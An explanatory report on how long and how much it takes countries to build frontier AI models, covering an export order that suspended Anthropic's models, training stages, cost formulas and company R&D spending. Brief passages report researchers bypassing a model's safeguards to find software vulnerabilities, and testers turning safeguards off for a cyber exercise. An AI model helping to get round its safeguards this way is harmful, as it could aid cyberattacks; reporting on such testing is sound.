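# How long and how much it takes to build a national or regional frontier AI model

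## What a national or regional frontier model is and how one is built

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that is among the most capable in existence at a given date. General-purpose means that the same model can write text and code, work through scientific problems and operate other software. A national or regional frontier model is one that a country, or a bloc such as the European Union, builds and controls itself, usually through a company or institute subject to its laws. Today only the United States and China have developers at or near the frontier. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about ninety per cent, and classes every other state as dependent on them to some degree.

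### A standard that moves

Which models count as frontier depends on the date, because the leaders change within months. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers) into a single Intelligence Index. In early 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the index with 50 points, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. By September Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and Claude Fable 5, only three months old, was fourth. In November none of the three early leaders was in the top four, which were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in that order, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model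 in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable, because the firm replaces tests as models master them. When version 4.0 came in, the top score fell from 73 to 50. Comparisons within one version are safer and show the same movement. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, while the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Sol for everyday work. A country that set out in September to match GPT-6 Astra, then the joint leader, would two months later have been aiming for the level of OpenAI's smaller, cheaper model.

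Distance from the leaders is therefore easiest to express in time. Capability lag is the number of months between a leading model reaching some level of capability and another developer's model reaching it. Some developers choose to be fast followers, which aim to stay a steady few months behind the leaders at lower cost.

### The directive of June 2026

Governments were discussing "sovereign AI" well before 2026. The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses the term for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. In June 2026 an American export order caused the kind of loss of service that such strategies are meant to guard against.

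On June 9 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running.

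The US government issued the directive in response to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the finding, later reported that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Whether or not the directive was justified, a hospital or ministry abroad that used the model lost access to it.

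The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown found no earlier case in which the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology, and the department had concluded in three advisory opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export. One customer with staff in Canada sued. The possibility of such a lawsuit does little to reassure a foreign government, since the models became unavailable immediately and courts take time.

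Access returned in steps, starting on June 26, when a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), that group included over 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests, and it promised the government early access to future models for testing.

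Eighteen days understates the effect on other countries. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been in talks over Mythos since late May. By the time it began testing Mythos 5, a newer version, 5.1, existed that it did not have, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Britain's AI security institute reportedly did not have 5.1 either.

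Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, describes European reactions. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. In India, the debate included proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. These ambitions predated the order. The European Commission had published its technological sovereignty package on June 3, nine days before the letter.

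Some analysts question whether countries should build frontier models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* calls full technological sovereignty unachievable. Woodward and Rogoyski think that only a handful of states at most can train models at the leaders' pace. They consider it more realistic to aim for control over data and inference (running a trained model).

### The stages of development

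The first steps in a project are to secure funding before there are any results, decide who will own the model and who may use it, and hire staff, above all people who have already trained a large model. The budget has to cover the programme cost, which is everything the project spends, including experiments, failed runs, staff, data, sites, power and testing. The final run, the training run that produces the released model, is only one part of that cost.

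Computing and power come next, and they require the most construction. Training takes place on thousands of specialised chips, or many more, working in step. Because chips differ in speed, planners count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. The chips need a data centre with a very large electricity supply. Time to power is the time from the decision to build such a centre until it has electricity and is running. A developer without one big site can try distributed training, which trains one model across data centres in different places, but the chips then have to exchange data over long distances.

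A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for customers with American headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A national project may therefore need an American export licence before it can begin, even if the country wants its own model to escape American export controls.

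In the data stage, developers gather text, program code, images and other material, remove duplicates and rubbish, and sort out the rights to use it. A national project usually wants more material in its own languages than the web readily supplies. It also needs tasks with answers that a computer can check, for use late in training. One shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is cheap, but it requires access to the stronger model, and the developers of such models often forbid distillation in their terms of use.

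Before the final run, researchers train many small models to compare designs and mixtures of data, and then extrapolate the results to the full size. But an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and some large runs break down and have to start again. These experiments require chips, often the same ones needed for the final run, and researchers with good judgement.

Pre-training is the first and general stage of training proper. A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters; the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3, for instance, has 2.8 trillion. During pre-training the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text (a token), and the training program nudges the parameters so as to shrink the error. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For pre-training, engineers estimate it as

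C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Take an invented model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and reads 20 trillion tokens. It needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 10,000 of them finish the job in about five weeks. The leading developers' runs are larger.

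After pre-training, a model continues text well but is a poor assistant. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason and carry out tasks. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. Reinforcement learning requires computing, well-made tasks and reliable scoring, and is a substantial part of building a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to combined bets on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend).

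The developer then tests what harm the model could do and how easily users can get past its safeguards. This safety testing needs outside testers as well as the developer's own staff. Before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI security institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, and in the last month Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Testing reduces the chance of a surprise after release but cannot rule it out, and the Commerce Department's letter still came three days after Fable 5's release.

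The end point is qualified deployment, meaning release to a defined set of users after the model has passed the tests and met the security requirements and legal duties for that use. The set can be small. Mythos 5 went to selected defenders of critical software, and GPT-6 Astra went to a limited group of organisations some days before it went to the general public. Deployment also requires chips to process users' requests, as well as protection against theft of the model's parameters.

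Several of these stages can overlap. Staff can collect data and run experiments on rented chips while builders work on the data centre. Researchers can rehearse post-training on a smaller model and design safety tests long before the final model exists. But the final run cannot start until enough chips have electricity, and full post-training cannot start until the model has been pre-trained. The last round of safety tests has to be done on the finished model, because further training can change how a model behaves.

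### Three different goals

A usable national model, a model trained at frontier scale, and one that matches frontier performance take different amounts of work to build, though politicians tend to treat them as one aim in their announcements.

A usable national model does useful work in the country's own languages and institutions and is under national control. It need not rank among the best in the world. Its developers can skip most of pre-training by starting from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models. She doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of a race.

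Frontier training scale means training compute comparable to that of the leading models of the same date. A government with enough money and chips can, in principle, buy it. Frontier parity means measured capability equal to that of the leading models of the same date, which a government cannot buy from a supplier. If a minister announces as many chips as the leading developers have, the country would have the means to reach frontier training scale but might not reach parity.

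Parity also depends on the task. In September Kimi K3 was one of the two strongest open-weight models on the Intelligence Index. In July British and American government testers had tried it on a 32-step exercise in a simulated company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the best American models completed an average of 28.5 steps and Kimi K3 only 17. Kimi K3 finished the whole exercise once in ten tries, while the strongest American models finished it six or seven times. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the gap would have been somewhat smaller for ordinary customers. Still, a model can look close to the leaders on a general ranking and trail them badly at cyber operations, the ability that led Washington to cut off access in June.

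The June episode supports different goals depending on what a government fears. Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout, so foreign users lost the advantage of the best model over the next best. Only a model at or near parity with the best would have replaced that. If a government fears that a future order might cover every American model, a usable national model would make up for much of the loss at far lower cost.

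### The default path and the accelerated path

How long development takes depends on how a country runs the project. On the default path, the project waits for ordinary budget rounds, tenders and permits, queues for a grid connection like any other large customer, and recruits at normal salaries. On the accelerated path, the state or its investors concentrate the funding, rent computing capacity instead of waiting for a new site, give the project priority for power and permits, hire people with frontier experience, and run stages in parallel.

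Acceleration mostly shortens the wait before the final run. It does less to shorten the run itself, whose length depends on the number of chips. It can also add risk, because a team that starts the final run before finishing its experiments may have to repeat the run. Renting chips has another drawback for a project whose purpose is independence. If the chips belong to an American cloud company, the project depends, at least until training ends, on a supplier under the same jurisdiction that issued the June directive.

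## Cost models of a single training run

Developers rarely publish the price of a training run, so analysts estimate it from the size of the model, the amount of data, the speed of the chips and the hourly price of a chip. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to determine because the leading companies keep most of them secret.

### Computing and duration

In the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, which estimates compute from parameters (N) and tokens (D), N counts only the active parameters. Most large open-weight models are now "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Moonshot's model card for *Kimi K3* lists 896 experts, with 16 selected per token, so only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are active. Using the total in the formula would overestimate the compute by a factor of about 27.

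The length of the run follows from

T = C ÷ (n × p × u)

where n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip and u is the utilisation, the share of the peak that the run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so u is well below 100%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pre-training on the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, in which the chips spend most of their time generating the model's attempts: 5–20% in the main text of their article and 1–10% in its appendix.

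A.X K2, which the telecoms company SK Telecom built for the South Korean government's sovereign foundation model project, allows a rough check. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 33 billion active parameters and about 8.2 trillion pre-training tokens, which makes 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company based its compute budget on about 70 days of training on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. To meet that schedule, each chip would have had to sustain about 5.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 23% of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic. That is near the middle of Denain and Wu's range, though 70 days was the plan and the actual run may have differed. SK Telecom had gathered about 16.2 trillion tokens, but the compute budget allowed it to train on only about half of them.

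For the leading models, neither N nor D is public. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI development, partly makes up for this by estimating a model's training compute from models with known compute and matching benchmark scores. These estimates are imprecise, and they can't be used to test whether more compute makes better models, because they are based on that assumption. Grok 4, the 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

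Estimates of the training compute for 2026's frontier models are mostly informed guesses. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall computing supply that the company had trained Mythos with around 10²⁷ FLOP. The analysis notes that this is about what Epoch AI's long-run trend predicts for a model of that date, but reports finding no reliable estimates for recent models. Agreement with the trend is weak support because individual developers do depart from it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training in 2025 to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, but OpenAI broke that pattern.

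### A worked example

Suppose that Greenblatt is right and a country wants to do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on Nvidia's GB300, a chip that AI companies were renting in 2026. Its peak in 16-bit arithmetic is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 2.5 times that of an H100. At 40% utilisation, which is optimistic for a new team, each chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second. The run would then take 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, on 10,000 chips, and 116 days on 100,000.

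| Utilisation | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 100,000 chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.2 years | 3.8 months | $1.4 billion |
| 30% | 4.2 years | 5.1 months | $1.9 billion |
| 20% | 6.3 years | 7.6 months | $2.9 billion |

The smaller cluster would take too long. Its model would be obsolete by the time it was finished, and a developer that started later could use better chips and training methods. If these improve at a combined rate g, a run that has to end on a fixed date and keeps the chips and methods it started with yields useful computing in proportion to T × e^(−gT), where T is its length. This is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year training methods become three times as efficient and chips give 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 per year, and the longest run worth doing lasts about 8.6 months (with a 90% interval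 of 6.1 to 14.2). At 40% utilisation, the country would need about 44,000 GB300s to finish within that time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take over nine months, which is slightly too long.

A cluster of 100,000 GB300s is equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest data centre had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, so no single site could have housed this run until mid-2025. Today the cluster would make up about a sixth of the largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts at 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

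The cost by rental is simply

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The run needs 10²⁷ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹² chip-seconds, or 278 million chip-hours. Halving the number of chips doubles the time but doesn't change the cost. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3,800 per chip per month, or $5.20 an hour. At that rate, the run would cost about $1.4 billion. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's share prospectus as saying that Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, so the run would cost slightly more than one month of that contract.

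Either party can end the same contract with 90 days' notice, but the run in the example lasts 116 days. A country that rented on these terms could lose its chips before the model was finished.

A developer that owns its chips spends the money differently. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charge a run with the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts, plus electricity:

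cost ≈ V × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 + energy

V is the value of one chip at the start, including its share of servers and network. The 8,760 converts hours into years. The 0.32 is the yearly depreciation rate, which the study bases on how quickly newer chips offer more computing per dollar. At that rate, a chip is worth about 72% of its price after a year. The energy cost is the number of chip-hours times the power per chip, including cooling, times the price of electricity.

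Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle cost $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, or $50,000 each. At that price, the 250,000 H100-equivalents in the example run would cost $12.5 billion to buy. They lose about a tenth of their value, or $1.3 billion, over the 116-day run. FutureSearch estimates that each GB300 uses 3.1 kilowatts, which implies 860 gigawatt-hours of electricity for the run. At an assumed $100 per megawatt-hour, the electricity costs another $86 million. The total is again about $1.4 billion.

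The close match is partly luck. The $35 billion also paid for buildings and power equipment, which Cottier and colleagues' method leaves out and which keep their value longer than chips. But Epoch AI now finds that computing power per dollar improves by 49% a year, faster than the study assumed. If chips lose value at that pace, the total rises to about $1.7 billion.

The $12.5 billion purchase price may matter more to a finance ministry than the $1.4 billion amortised cost. Amortised cost is the right measure for a company that will use its chips for years on other models and for paying customers. A country that builds a site for one model has to pay the full purchase price before the run starts, and it recovers the remaining value only if it has more work for the chips.

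### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues studied how fast training costs were growing. They looked at 41 models released from October 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They collected 142 prices for 24 types of chip, of which 52 were purchase prices and 90 were rental prices. Where they had only the price of a bare chip, they multiplied it by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. Google does not sell its own chips, called TPUs, so the researchers estimated what those cost to make.

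The cost of the final run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices gave almost the same growth, a factor of 2.5 a year, but their costs were about twice as high on average. The researchers attributed this gap to few developers paying the public rental price, since they own their hardware or have private rental deals. The growth rate is more robust than the cost estimate for any one model, but it also depends on the sample, and rises to about three times a year when the models whose costs relied on the TPU estimates are excluded. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), a summary of the study's first version, covers 45 models and gives the same central rate.

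The most expensive run in the sample was OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, which cost $40 million by the amortised method. Its hardware cost about $800 million to buy. The forecast was that the cost of the most expensive run would grow 2.4 times a year from that $40 million and pass $1 billion around the start of 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected this sooner, saying in April 2024 that a single run would cost close to $1 billion that year.

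With less than a month to go, the recorded estimates fall short of the forecast. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database month by month, in 2023 dollars. In July 2026 the record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Over forty months, that is only about a doubling each year. The forecast's growth rate would have put the record at about eighteen times the cost of GPT-4 by then.

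But the database has cost estimates for only some models, and the newest and largest are the most likely to be missing. If Anthropic did use 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos, the worked example suggests that the forecast came true some months early. Other estimates of annual cost growth are also higher than the study's 2.4 times. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, found growth of 2.8 times a year for the largest models, and Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5. Epoch's other trends imply a similar rate, since training compute grows fivefold each year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much of it (5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4). So the first billion-dollar run has probably happened, but no public record confirms it.

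For a national project, the growth rate of training costs is as important as their current level. At a growth rate of 3.5 times a year, a budget that would pay for a leading run today would pay for less than a third of one a year from now. A government that takes two years to approve the money would need about twelve times as much.

### A usable model for Brazil or Mexico

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) estimates what Brazil or Mexico would pay to train a model good enough for schools, courts and public offices. It fixes the training compute at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the scale of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and about a three-hundredth of the run in the worked example. It compares two chips, the H100 and the older A100, and two run lengths, 90 and 150 days.

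The total cost was $8–14 million with H100s and $20–33 million with A100s. An A100 costs $12,000 and an H100 $33,000, but by the study's figures an A100 does less than a sixth of the work. Electricity cost at most $0.4 million. The highest power draw was 1.5 megawatts, which an urban industrial park can supply. By comparison, 100,000 GB300s would draw about 310 megawatts.

Malagon and colleagues recommend a 150-day training run over a 90-day one to save money. The longer run costs less only because it needs fewer chips and they charge the project the full purchase price of each. A project that rented its chips would pay for the same number of chip-hours either way.

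The study's published totals need some correction. Its formula gives about 350 H100s for the 90-day run and 210 for the 150-day run, but the text gives 350 for the longer run. The study also says Brazil's 16% import duty adds millions to the cost, but its cost table shows almost identical hardware costs for Mexico and Brazil. With both the formula and the duty applied, the H100 runs cost about $9–15 million in Mexico and $10–17 million in Brazil.

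The assumed speed makes a bigger difference. Malagon and colleagues assume an H100 will sustain 55% of its peak 8-bit speed, or 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. SK Telecom planned on half that speed from a newer chip whose peak is more than twice as high. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 40% of its 16-bit peak, the project would have to buy nearly three times as many chips and pay $25–41 million before any duty. That is still under the study's $52 million ceiling for such a project, so its main conclusion holds.

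Renting would be far cheaper. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, the run takes about 2.1 million chip-hours, which would cost $3–6 million at Denain and Wu's price range of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. SK Telecom's planned 70-day run would take 860,000 B200-hours, or about $4.5 million at the rate Anthropic pays. A middle-income country can afford a run of this size. The resulting model would be similar in scale to one released at the end of 2024, far behind the 2026 frontier, though it may well be enough for a ministry.

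### Errors and omissions

These formulas multiply or divide by each input, so a factor-of-two error in compute, utilisation or price makes the cost wrong by a factor of two. Errors in several inputs can compound. Denain and Wu's utilisation range changes the cost by a factor of 2.3, and their price range changes it by a factor of two. For 10²⁷ FLOP on chips as fast as the H100, the most favourable utilisation and price give $1.2 billion, and the least favourable give $5.6 billion. Utilisation and price are unlikely to both be at their extremes, but a government that gives its parliament a single figure should expect it to be wrong by half or more.

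A cost model can easily miss the effects of number format and reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu put the peak speed of 8-bit training at about 1.5 times that of 16-bit training, which would cut the 116-day run to about 76 days at the same utilisation. If reinforcement learning makes up a fifth of the 10²⁷ operations and achieves 10% utilisation instead of 40%, that fifth takes four times as long. The whole run then needs 60% more chip-hours, takes 185 days and costs $2.3 billion. Developers have moved a growing share of training to this stage, so cost models that apply a pre-training utilisation to the entire run will increasingly underestimate its cost.

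A new national team would probably start at the slow end of all these ranges. The formula takes utilisation as given, but high utilisation comes from engineers who have tuned large clusters before.

The cost models also leave out whole categories of spending. Cottier and colleagues did not count data purchases, interest on money borrowed for chips, or any part of the data centre other than its servers and network. When they looked at the full development of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost, and experiments and failed attempts raised the computing to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. The formula for duration starts counting only when all the chips are installed and powered. It also assumes that the run succeeds the first time, whereas a team that has to start over halfway through pays for one and a half runs.

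## Company records of spending and time

A cost model covers only a single training run. A developer's total spending is harder to find out, but records now exist for three companies. Journalists saw documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in 2024, and two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, had to publish their accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. All three spent several times as much on research and development (R&D) as on their final training runs.

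### OpenAI's computing in 2024

In the investor documents, OpenAI reported spending $3 billion on computing for training and $1.8 billion on computing for serving users in 2024. It also recorded $1 billion for research computing, which was one year's share of a larger sum spread over several years. If the sum was spread over two years, as Epoch AI assumed, OpenAI spent $2 billion on research computing in 2024 and $5 billion on all R&D computing, including training.

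Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models that OpenAI released or announced over roughly the following year. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive. Epoch AI estimated that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million and multiplying the high ends gives $1.2 billion, with a geometric mean of about $390 million. Epoch AI put the total for all the final runs at about $480 million, or 9.6% of spending on R&D computing. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models write), basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

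These numbers are uncertain. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections, and the two-year spread is a guess. The final runs' share would be 12% with no spread and 8% with a three-year spread. The cost of GPT-4.5 affects the share more. If it was $1.2 billion, final runs still took only about a quarter of the total.

The share of OpenAI's R&D computing used for final training runs probably fell further in 2025. Its spending on R&D computing rose to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI, which also thinks GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's. For 2026, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing, roughly triple its 2025 budget, by Epoch AI's count. That sum includes the computing used to serve users.

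### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost for a frontier-class model is far lower, at the $5.576 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

The number is believable for what it covers. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pre-training used 2.66 million of the chip-hours, so each chip sustained about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is 35% of the chip's 16-bit peak, which is very good but achievable.

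DeepSeek stated in the same report that the sum left out earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also left out salaries, the data itself and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Buying them at $33,000 each, the price Malagon and colleagues used for an H100, would have cost $68 million, twelve times the sum DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's sister company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had by then owned a cluster of about 10,000 older A100s for years.

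Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, an essay on what a coalition of middle powers would need to reach the frontier, calls such figures "wildly misleading" as a guide to a programme's needs. Leicht grants that a final run in 2025 may have cost only a few million dollars. But the developer also needs computing power for experiments and for its researchers' coding agents, and both pre-training and post-training have become much more expensive since. The cost of running coding agents is easy to overlook because it barely existed when DeepSeek trained V3. A national project whose staff write most of their code with AI can't rent that AI from Anthropic or OpenAI indefinitely if it wants independence, so it will eventually need the computing power to run its own.

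### The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu is a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing, as Mo and Chen reported for Reuters. It listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology and now calls itself Z.ai. MiniMax, from Shanghai, makes video, speech and music models as well as language models. Both are much closer than OpenAI to the size a middle-sized country might fund.

| R&D expenses | Zhipu | MiniMax |
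|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $12 million | $11 million |
| 2023 | $73 million | $70 million |
| 2024 | $305 million | $189 million |
| 2025 | $442 million | $253 million |
| First half of 2026 | $317 million | $297 million |

MiniMax reports in dollars. Its figures up to 2024 come from its *Accountants’ Report on Historical Financial Information*, and those for 2025 from its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Zhipu reports in yuan. Its figures are converted here at 7.2 yuan to the dollar, except for 2026, where the company gives its own dollar figure. The figures for its first two years come from its prospectus, as reported in GMT8 Press' *New stock news* (2025), and those for the next two from Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. The half-year figures are unaudited.

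Zhipu's R&D spending grew 38-fold in three years, and MiniMax's grew 24-fold. MiniMax spent more on R&D in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to cloud services for training. Keeping up has therefore cost more each year, even for companies behind the leaders.

As an AI laboratory matures, its main expense shifts from staff to computing. Computing services made up more than 70% of Zhipu's R&D spending in the first half of 2025, according to Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong as AI firms seek fresh funding*. The share was 17% in 2022, according to a reading of the prospectus in NueFunnel's blog post *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*.

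Companies do not report spending by model, so their accounts don't show what any one model cost. MiniMax's total also includes work on video and music that a national language-model project could skip.

### From the final run to the whole programme

Denain and Wu took the computing part of these R&D expenses from the two companies' listing documents. They estimated the cost of the final training runs from published model sizes and the ranges they assumed for utilisation and rental price. They matched each spending period with models released about one quarter later, because developers pay for training some months before a model's release.

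The cost of a whole programme includes staff, data and other expenses as well as computing. For MiniMax, this total can be calculated from the company's R&D expenses over the period Denain and Wu use, October 2024 to September 2025. These expenses were $189.0 million in 2024, including $138.7 million in the first nine months, which leaves $50.3 million for the last quarter. Adding $180.3 million for the first nine months of 2025 gives about $231 million.

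Zhipu's $216 million of computing implies about $300 million of R&D spending, based on the 72% computing share that NueFunnel gives for the first half of 2025. There is no comparable record for OpenAI. Its $5 billion of computing in 2024 implies a total of $7–10 billion if research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost, as they did for the four older models that Cottier and colleagues examined.

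| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | Oct 2024 – Sep 2025 | Jul 2024 – Jun 2025 |
| R&D computing | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs, share of R&D computing | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs, cost | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| R&D computing ÷ final runs | 10.4 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| All R&D | $7–10 billion | $231 million | $300 million |
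| All R&D ÷ final runs | 15–20 | 7 | 11 |

A developer that is already operating therefore spends roughly 7 to 20 times the cost of its final training runs. The upper end of this range is the least well supported, because it applies staff shares from 2020–2023 to a company whose computing costs have since risen sharply. At MiniMax, staff and depreciation together were only 23% of R&D spending in 2025.

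A newcomer also starts with nothing. MiniMax spent $450 million on R&D from the start of 2022 to September 2025, just before it released M2, a language model it described as approaching leading global standards. That is 14 times the cost of its final training runs in the last year of that period. For Zhipu, which spent about $610 million from 2022 to mid-2025, the ratio is 23. These ratios are probably too high for a project that begins today, because methods that both companies had to work out for themselves are now public. But they suggest that the ratio of 7 is too low for a newcomer.

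If a programme costs 7 to 20 times as much as its training run, the 10²⁷ FLOP run in the worked example, at about $1.4 billion, implies a programme cost of $10–28 billion. The same range gives $40–110 million for DeepSeek-V3. Malagon and colleagues proposed a model for Brazil or Mexico whose run would cost $3–6 million on rented chips, and even a multiplier of 7 puts that programme at $21–42 million. A ministry that copies a published recipe might spend less, but it would have to get by with few experiments and a good deal of luck.

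A ratio from small companies may also hold for a billion-dollar run. The best evidence is that OpenAI spent 35 times as much on R&D computing as MiniMax, yet final runs took less than a quarter of that spending at both companies. Spending on experiments seems to grow with spending on final runs. If anything, the ratio has risen since the four older models, where it was only 1.2 to 4.

Some known errors bias the estimates in different directions. The MiniMax estimate depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, final runs fall to 12.2% of R&D computing (90% interval of 6.4 to 23.5%). This is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes research on video. For Zhipu, Denain and Wu could count only services bought from outside suppliers. But Zhipu also leased computing equipment in 2024 and booked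 it as capital expenditure, which totaled 462 million yuan ($64 million) that year. Its true ratio is therefore higher than the one in the table.

### Can a follower skip the experiments?

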